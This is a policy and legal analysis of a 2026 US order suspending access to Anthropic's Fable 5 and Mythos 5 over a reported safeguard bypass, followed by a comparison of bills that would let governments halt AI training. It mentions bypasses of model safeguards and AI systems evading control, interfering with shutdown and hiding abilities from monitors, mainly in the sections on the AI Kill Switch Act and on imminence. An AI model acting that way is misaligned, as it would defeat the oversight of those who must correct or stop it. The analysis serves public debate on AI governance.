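Anthropic responded on the day of the letter in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique was narrow and had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. Testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards before release, and none had found a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every bypass, so a standard of recalling models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases.

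Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the one demonstration of an exploit, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, offered some outside support. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), she said that she had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and that the prompts supported defensive work.

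Anthropic's account of the specific finding is more convincing, because keeping Fable 5 from foreign users does little good if they can get the same help from a Chinese model. The government's broader worry is harder to dismiss. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal bypass, and one for Fable 5 could have given the public something close to Mythos 5. A small failure of the safeguards is some evidence that a large one is possible, though it does not show how likely that is.

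The bypass also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners and had fewer safeguards to get around. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. That would better explain the order's scope, but the report relied on an unnamed source. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass.

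### Interim controls on emerging technology

One of the two legal grounds the letter cited was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The statute's examples of interim controls include a notice to an individual exporter, so a private letter was an acceptable form.

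The procedure before the is-informed letter is a bigger problem. Congress wanted several agencies to identify emerging technologies together, with public notice and comment. BIS had avoided this part of ECRA in October 2022 to save time. In June 2026 the department used the power, apparently without following that process. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick about this in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He said that is-informed letters don't require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

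Kessler's answer works for ordinary is-informed letters, which rest on rules BIS has already issued. It is less persuasive for a power that depends on agencies first identifying a technology. The government could reply that an interim control would be useless if officials had to finish a public consultation first. That is a fair argument for delaying public comment, but it doesn't explain why the other departments had no formal role.

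It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology", which ECRA defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in an analysis on Mondaq that the letter never identified that item, and that the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Loveless sets out the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good reason for Congress to want models covered, but it does not settle whether the definition already covers them.

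### A rule about particular countries

The other legal ground was section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the June letter applied to every foreign person, so a Canadian lawyer and a Japanese bank also needed a licence.

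Officials could defend the wide scope by pointing to the risk of diversion. Anthropic already blocks access from inside China, so a Chinese agency would have to connect through another country or use a false identity. A restriction on China alone would have added little to Anthropic's own block. The Diffusion Rule required licences worldwide for a similar reason.

But that argument has no clear limit, because a foreign agent could also use an American's account, which an export rule cannot prevent. The government had also made no public finding about the hundreds of millions of other people it was cutting off. The rule's wording about specific exports is hard to apply to every foreigner's use of a product. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on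 these grounds unprecedented. The order was hardest to justify for Anthropic's foreign employees, because the company knew who they were and could check them individually.

### Is an answer from a model an export?

Even if Fable 5 was a controlled technology, Anthropic needed a licence only to export it. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might count as the export: the weights, access to the running model, and the model's answers.

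Sending the models' weights abroad would clearly be an export, and showing them to a foreign employee in San Francisco would probably be a deemed export. Ordinary customers never receive the weights, because they send questions to Anthropic's servers and get text back. A control limited to the weights would therefore have affected almost nobody outside the company. Rozenshtein notes that it could also have kept foreign researchers at Anthropic from fixing the problem that worried the government.

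The letter treated remote use as a "release" of the model. BIS had taken a different view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a release has to reveal the underlying technology. Seeing an item briefly does not necessarily reveal its technology, and theoretical or potential access is not enough. A Fable 5 user does not see the model's weights, design or source code.

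The export rules make a similar distinction for ordinary programs. Giving a foreigner in the United States source code can be a deemed export, but giving them object code, the version a computer runs, is not. BIS excludes object code even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from it. The exclusion covers only deemed exports, so sending object code abroad can still require a licence. The exclusion therefore helps Anthropic most with foreign users inside the United States. For users abroad, Anthropic would rely on the simpler argument that it had not sent them the model in any form.

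The government would probably cite distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting abilities this way, so it could hardly deny the risk. The Harvard article argues that if object code does not count as a release merely because someone could laboriously reverse engineer it, model access should not count as one merely because someone could distill the model. The comparison seems right for an ordinary customer but is weaker for a laboratory that sends millions of carefully chosen questions, because at some point the replies transfer much of what the model can do. A rule limited to that kind of bulk use would have had a better legal basis than one covering everyone.

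Rozenshtein suggests that some of the models' answers might be controlled technology, if they contain information necessary to develop or use an item the EAR already cover, such as software for cyberattacks. This theory avoids the dispute over release, because a user plainly receives the answer. But it covers only dangerous answers, and not, for example, a contract summary for a Canadian law firm. The letter restricted the models without mentioning particular outputs or the controlled items they might help with.

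To justify a complete ban this way, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The dispute over the bypass would then matter legally, and a court would want more than verbal evidence. Even so, the article in Harvard Law Review argues that answers nobody has yet requested are only "potential access", which BIS does not treat as a release.

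The EAR exclude published software, but this exclusion was a weaker defence for Anthropic than it looks, because the company offered Fable 5 as a service and kept the weights secret. The Harvard article calls the defence plausible because so many people use Fable 5. However, Anthropic could not easily argue both that customers never receive the model and that it had already published the model.

The government's position was weaker here than in its November 2026 rule on rented computing power. That rule at least concerned chips that had left the United States, while in June only the models' answers had left. The Remote Access Security Act might not have solved the problem either, because it covers remote use of items that the EAR already control.

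### Could another law have supported the order?

BIS could have revived 4E091, the unenforced category for model weights that was still in its regulations, but this would not have settled the argument about remote access.

IEEPA covers transactions as well as exports, and the Treasury already uses it to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But IEEPA bars the President from restricting "informational materials", such as books and films. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that challenged the order in court, argued that this exemption protects Fable 5 and its output. The Treasury could answer that its rules exempt only material that already exists, whereas a model generates each reply on request. No court has decided whether the exemption applies. ECRA has no equivalent exemption.

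The existing emergency over foreign threats to American communications technology would also have been an awkward basis, because it was meant to keep risky foreign products out of the United States and requires officials to identify particular foreign adversaries. IEEPA therefore gave the government more room to control a service but would have pushed it towards covering fewer countries. IEEPA might have supported a ban on access for named Russian or Chinese organisations.

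### How the order worked as a pre-emptive control

The order took effect within hours, faster than any of the chip rules, because Anthropic ran Fable 5 on servers it controlled and could turn the model off at once. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. In this case the servers were one. The objection is stronger for open models, and for what the order required, which was to separate foreign users from American ones.

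The letter left American citizens free to use Fable 5, but they lost access too because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. The order therefore had an effect inside the United States that export law does not directly allow. A government that lacks the power to recall a model at home could get much the same result by demanding a nationality check that the developer cannot carry out. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect information about users' citizenship, so the method may not work as well again.

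The shutdown also took a tool away from people defending computer systems. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from large companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

There was little public evidence for the order. The letter cited the risk of diversion to military intelligence but did not describe the flaw or what Anthropic had to do to get the control lifted. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's assessment of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". He referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, but the government had not published an assessment. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Secrecy may have been sensible while the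 flaw was unfixed, but officials could have given Anthropic the details privately.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a real chance to act first. Sacks says Amodei refused a request to fix the problem. A person close to the company told Reuters that the administration had contacted it on the Friday of the letter. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had at most a day to respond.

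After the talks began, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for testing. The order thus gave officials a good deal of leverage, though the main technical fix took less than three weeks and might not have required a worldwide shutdown.

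Neither side had an agreed measure of how bad a bypass must be before a government steps in. Anthropic has since proposed one, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easy it is to find

Amazon's technique would score low on the first, according to Anthropic's own tests. A developer has an interest in how such a scale works, so officials would need to test the results themselves. As another improvement, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify which technical features make a model dangerous and publish a temporary control on any model that has them. Other developers would then know whether they were covered.

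The government restricted one company, Anthropic, whose relations with the administration were already hostile. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which made it look more like retaliation, although Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* said it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. There is some evidence that the government's concern extended to other companies. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model, at the government's request, to a short list of partners, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes as government-approved.

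OpenAI did this without a public order, which suggests how the voluntary system was beginning to work. When a House member asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The executive order of June 2 had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but after June 12 developers had reason to expect one if they declined to take part.

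### Users in allied countries

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but the order made no exception for British users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

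Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence and that the US government can withdraw it within days. They don't think most countries can solve this by training their own models. The cost of a leading model doubles or more each year, rising by a factor of up to three and a half, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for such systems. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, share computing power with neighbours and keep open models in reserve on machines they control.

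The open models come mostly from China, and they are improving quickly. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, British and American government testers compared it with the leading American models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the American models completed 28.5. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would probably have done less.

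These results support the argument for acting early, since the American models were still well ahead and restricting them could deny an attacker something useful. But that lead may not last long, and each sudden shutdown gives allies another reason to rely on Chinese models, which Washington can't switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski note that most successful break-ins result from basic security failings, so the immediate harm to allies was probably modest, though the damage to their trust in American suppliers may last longer than the 18 days.

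### The lawsuit that ended early

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion is an American company that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada. It asked the judge to cancel the order, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it also planned to seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its product, and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA.

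Legion, as a customer, would probably have had standing. ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review would have been an obstacle, though not necessarily to a claim that officials clearly went beyond the statute. The court never reached these questions because Legion dropped its case within days of the news that the government had withdrawn the order (Sawicki 2026, Law360). The encryption cases of the 1990s ended similarly.

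### What the Pentagon case suggests about deference

A related dispute gives some idea of how judges might have treated the order. When Anthropic rejected Hegseth's demands over the military use of Claude, he designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend one designation while it heard the case. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed a financial risk to one company against having judges manage the supply of AI "during an active military conflict".

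On September 25 the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do national security work, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation, as Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority accepted a forecast of what a company might do as sufficient grounds to act, and a pre-emptive control needs the same kind of reasoning.

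Rita Lin, a trial judge in San Francisco, had ruled the other way in August. She struck down the parallel designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop dealing with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's evidentiary record "slim."

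The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more for the export order because that court would have heard any appeal in Legion's case. But the ruling concerned the Pentagon's choice of its own suppliers, and judges usually give the government more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator of sales between private parties. Legion's main argument also depended on what ECRA allows, so a court could have accepted every official prediction about Fable 5 and still decided that answering a foreigner's question does not export the model.

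## Bills and laws that would let governments stop training

The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 did not tell Anthropic what it had to do to get the restriction lifted. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have tried to settle such questions in advance. A hypothetical case shows how far their laws and bills would go. Suppose an American developer plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations on its own chips in Texas and sell it worldwide. Before training starts, and before anyone has been hurt, outside evaluators who tested the developer's current model warn that the next one may be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

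### What the European Union can block

The European Union's AI Act is already in force. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. About 3,000 H100s could do that much training in 98 days. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips long before they use them, so the notice can arrive before training ends.

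The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model. The Commission can then demand documents and test the model. If the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern", it can tell the developer to reduce the risk. Where necessary, it can restrict sales of the model or have the developer withdraw it from the market. It may negotiate first and make the developer's promises binding. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must give the developer reasons and normally at least ten working days to respond. The developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. The Act sets no expiry date for a restriction.

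These powers would not stop the run in Texas, because they concern the European market, and the Act exempts the development of a model before it goes on sale. The Commission could warn the company that it might never be able to sell the model in Europe. That might discourage an expensive run, but the company could still train the model for American customers or for its own use.

Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Illinois also requires them to undergo audits. None of these laws authorises officials to halt training.

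### What counts as imminent

The *FRONTIER Act* has the most detailed procedure of the American bills. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

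The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. An imminent catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending".

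The bill requires the risk to be imminent, not the harm. If a model can already help someone make a biological weapon, the risk is arguably present even if no attack is likely for a year. A Secretary who wanted to act early would read the bill this way. The developer would reply that Congress must have meant "imminent" to require more than the presence of a risk. The bill sets no minimum probability or time limit that would settle the argument.

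The evaluators' warning raises a more basic problem, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and the planned model has not been trained. The Secretary could point out that the bill expressly covers development, and that it counts a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. That argument is reasonable once a training run is under way, but weak before then. The Secretary might instead restrict the company's internal use of its current model, if the company were using it to build the next one, but would then have to find that this use itself presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

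Suppose the company starts training and the Secretary decides that the bill applies. The order could run as follows:

- **Day 0:** The Secretary serves a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The company must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary finds in writing that there is no time.
- **Day 10:** This is the last day for the company to ask for a hearing at the Commerce Department, where the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
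- **Day 40:** The Secretary must have decided the case, if the company waited until day 10 to ask.
- **Day 45:** The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one, which requires a full written finding.
- **Day 135:** A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it for up to 90 more days on a new finding.

A company could shorten the provisional order to 37 days by asking for a hearing on the first day. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could carry up to ten years in prison.

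Except on constitutional claims, no court could review the order until it became final. The federal trial court in Washington would then have to hear the case quickly, but could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The company might therefore lose six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. By comparison, the Supreme Court ruled on Truman's seizure of the steel mills about eight weeks after he ordered it.

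The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would rule out an improvised order under the Defense Production Act for that reason. But an official could avoid the bill's safeguards by giving a different reason. For example, the bill would not necessarily have prevented the June order against Anthropic, because the Commerce Department cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get access.

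### After an incident, before a release or not at all

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. The law would be in place before a crisis, and a supporter's statement published by Lieu's office praised the two for acting "before a crisis forces the question". But the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred.

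Some incidents on the bill's list involve no injury or damage, such as a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down, hiding its abilities from a monitor or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. But behaviour during structured tests does not count, so the evaluators' warning would not be enough even if they had watched the current model deceive them in the laboratory.

The bill covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed, that is about 7 × 10^25 operations. That number would rise automatically as computing gets cheaper, although the Secretary would have to update the definition every year. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours and could challenge it in the D.C. Circuit, but the order would stay in force meanwhile and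 would have no expiry date.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced another bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal on September 29, 2025. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists it as referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme, and would ban them from releasing a model if they did not. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department could demand information about a developer's training methods, but the bill would not let it halt a training run. A developer that cooperated could release the model even after alarming test results, unless Congress passed another law.

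Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to impose the ban itself. They announced their bill in September 2026, after several incidents of AI models breaking through safeguards. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The pause would probably stop the Texas run without any finding about the run or the company.

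The permanent ban would be harder to apply. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary that defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans. Current models already exceed most people at some tasks and do worse at others. So an agency would need to decide which tasks count, and also forecast the abilities of a model that did not yet exist.

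### A waiting period for new models

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow development, a more modest request than an immediate halt. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) gives a reason to design such tools early. Leicht expects some attempt to slow AI soon, and thinks policymakers will use a flawed method if nobody has prepared a better one.

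According to Turan (2026), in June Dario Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed safety tests. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed that it also be able to block a training run that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". He wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model, submit to outside tests and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. He rejects a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

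Amodei's most original proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the abilities of future models. An agency could extend the period. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement, and to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself that exempts safety research.

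Research would continue during the wait, but with older models. Suppose a new model lets researchers work *s* times as fast as the old one. If they have to keep using the old one for *w* more days, the number of days of progress they lose is:

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If the new model makes researchers one and a half times as fast, a 90-day wait sets their work back 30 days. Over three generations of models, the delay would total 90 days. The delay grows as each new model speeds up research more, which is when slowing down would matter most.

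*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a more detailed model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. Anthropic has also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, which the group estimates will postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days.

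In the hypothetical case, the waiting period might keep the company's newest model from helping with the run for two or three months, but the run could still start. The government could use the power to block training to stop the run. "Unacceptable risk" is a lower standard than imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei leaves the procedure to lawmakers and asks only that it avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

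| | Who decides | What they must find | Could it stop the planned run? | Time limit | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Restriction is necessary and appropriate | No, but it could keep the model off the EU market | None | EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Doubtful before training starts | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Commerce hearing, then a court once the order is final |
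| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | No | None | Petition to the Secretary, then D.C. Circuit |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department runs the tests | Developer has not taken part | No | Release ban lasts until the developer complies | Ordinary courts |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress | None for the pause | Probably | Until federal rules are in place | Challenge to the law itself |
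| Amodei's outline | A government agency | Unacceptable risk to the public | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |

None of the American proposals is close to becoming law. The *FRONTIER Act* is waiting in committee (LegiScan, 2026), and any bill not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting another bill, which congressional staff considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it concerns catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects more interest once Democrats take control of both chambers in January. But in September President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown, and he could veto a bill.

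Congress is also divided over whether federal rules should replace state ones. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding duties on safety disclosure, audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a broader limit, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, from a budget bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts.

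### Does an imminence test come too late?

Much of the danger from a model may arise when training ends, before anyone outside the company can use it. Thieves can copy the finished weights, and a model that evades control might do so inside the developer's own data centre. An official who has to wait until a disaster is impending may be too late to order anything useful. Judge Warren made a similar argument in the *Progressive* case, saying that a court could correct a wrongful ban on publication but not a nuclear war.

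Defenders of an imminence test can answer that training takes months and is easy to interrupt. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so they can stop, test it and resume later with little loss. Officials could therefore require tests during training and order a halt if the results became alarming, instead of having to decide everything before training starts.

This answer is fairly good only if the law covers unfinished models and requires testing them. The FRONTIER Act is unclear about whether it covers unfinished models, and for testing it relies mainly on companies' own safety frameworks and outside assessments. Tests during training can also miss abilities that appear only later, when developers refine the model or connect it to other software.

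The bill's threshold could cause a further delay. Officials could raise the 10^26-operation threshold by regulation but could not lower it. As algorithms improve, developers might eventually be able to train a dangerous model with too little computing power to fall under the law. Congress would then have to pass another statute before the Secretary could issue an order.

Some critics think even a lower trigger would fail, because nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a particular model will be. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted in Common Dreams, warn that case-by-case approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI thinks Amodei's waiting periods would still let the industry move too fast. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research, and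 ultimately wants to pause that research and negotiate a slowdown with China.

A cap on computing power is simpler to apply, because officials can measure computing power more easily than danger. But it would restrict safe research along with dangerous research, and someone would still have to set and revise the limit. It would work better for slowing a whole industry than for dealing with one alarming model.

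The harm from a slowdown also depends on what China does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. It argues that the United States could slow down and keep its lead, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. This is a good reason to doubt that China would continue at the same speed, but the figures are estimates, and limits on American computing power would still shrink the lead. An order against one company would slow American development much less than a general pause, since other American developers would carry on.

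### Could a lower trigger be abused?

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks the regulator is the weak point of Amodei's plan. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies, which have many lawyers, to write the rules and shut out competitors.

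The first worry has a good deal of support, since the government recently restricted Anthropic's models during a bitter dispute with the company. A vague standard such as "unacceptable risk" would make a hostile order easier to justify. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in the Pentagon case also suggests that judges may accept an official's prediction about a company if the prediction seems reasonable.

The danger remains even with a strict trigger, because an official can claim that a risk is imminent as easily as that it is unacceptable. The developer's main protection is having someone else check the claim. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same Secretary would issue the provisional order and either decide the developer's challenge to it or choose the hearing officer. The bill would create an Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Secretary would appoint that person and could overrule them.

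The worry that these rules would favor incumbents is partly right. Under the FRONTIER Act, only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need an annual audit, so most start-ups would avoid the heaviest paperwork. But a halt could still protect the leading company by stopping its closest rival just before it caught up. The bill makes this more likely because its exception for publicly available information excludes information that people can get only from another AI model. The Secretary could therefore stop one developer because of abilities that a competitor already sells. Without this exclusion, the first dangerous model on the market would exempt all the others, but including it makes equal treatment of developers more important.

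Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI likes many of the ideas of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but says the company's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, Common Dreams reports. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. If Bullock is right, Anthropic has supported a narrower trigger in Congress than Amodei has called for in public. Companies have an interest in both triggers, so lawmakers should judge each on its merits.

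Voluntary promises avoid the risk of official abuse but are hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run or can confirm when the run starts. The company also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from its 14-day wait. Embedded evaluators could verify some of this. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that companies have not given evaluators quite the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

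### What an order should have to show

A better law would let officials act on strong evidence of a dangerous ability even if they could not say when someone would use it, but it would limit the first order more tightly than the FRONTIER Act does. In the hypothetical case, officials should have to name the ability they fear, publish their testing method, and explain why the current model's results support a forecast about the next one. The FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published a relevant method, so a Secretary who published nothing could skip the assessment.

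**Cost.** The developer would need about 90,000 H100s to finish the run in 98 days. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving them idle for 45 days would cost:

90,000 × 24 × 45 × $2 ≈ $194 million

A halt that would completely prevent a $1 billion disaster, the bill's minimum for property damage, is worth its cost only if the disaster has at least a 19 percent chance of happening. For a $100 billion disaster, a 0.2 percent chance is enough. If the halt would remove only half the risk, both percentages double. The true cost of the halt could be lower, because the company could use the chips for other work, or higher, because it would lose time to competitors. Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely, but officials should have to say roughly how likely they think the harm is and how much a halt would reduce the risk. The FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable safety measures involves weighing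 risks against benefits, but the Act does not require the Secretary to weigh them before issuing an emergency order.

A complete halt may also be unnecessary. Officials could let the company train to 10^26 operations, which would take about 33 days, and then require it to stop for tests. They could order better protection for the weights, or bar the company from using the model internally until evaluators had examined it. The FRONTIER Act would allow such partial restrictions but would not make the Secretary try them first. Under a necessity rule, the Secretary would have to explain why these restrictions were not enough.

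The length of an order should depend on the work to be done while it is in force. If the tests take three weeks, 45 days is too long for a first order. An extension should require new evidence or an explanation of why the tests are unfinished. The EU AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act set no expiry date for restrictions, so a company might have to prove that a restriction is no longer needed.

A judge should be able to review even a provisional order within days, in private if the evidence could help someone make a weapon. The court could appoint its own technical expert, since most judges cannot evaluate a forecast about an AI model. Quick review would make a lower threshold for issuing an order safer, because a mistaken order would do less damage. If a court decided that training or releasing a model involved protected speech, quick review would also help the government's case, since the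 encryption rules of the 1990s failed partly because they lacked prompt review.

Officials should apply the same test to every developer whose model has similar abilities, and publish their reasons if they restrict only one. That rule would have required the Commerce Department to explain in June why it restricted only Anthropic. Officials also should not be able to lift an order in exchange for money or concessions in another dispute.
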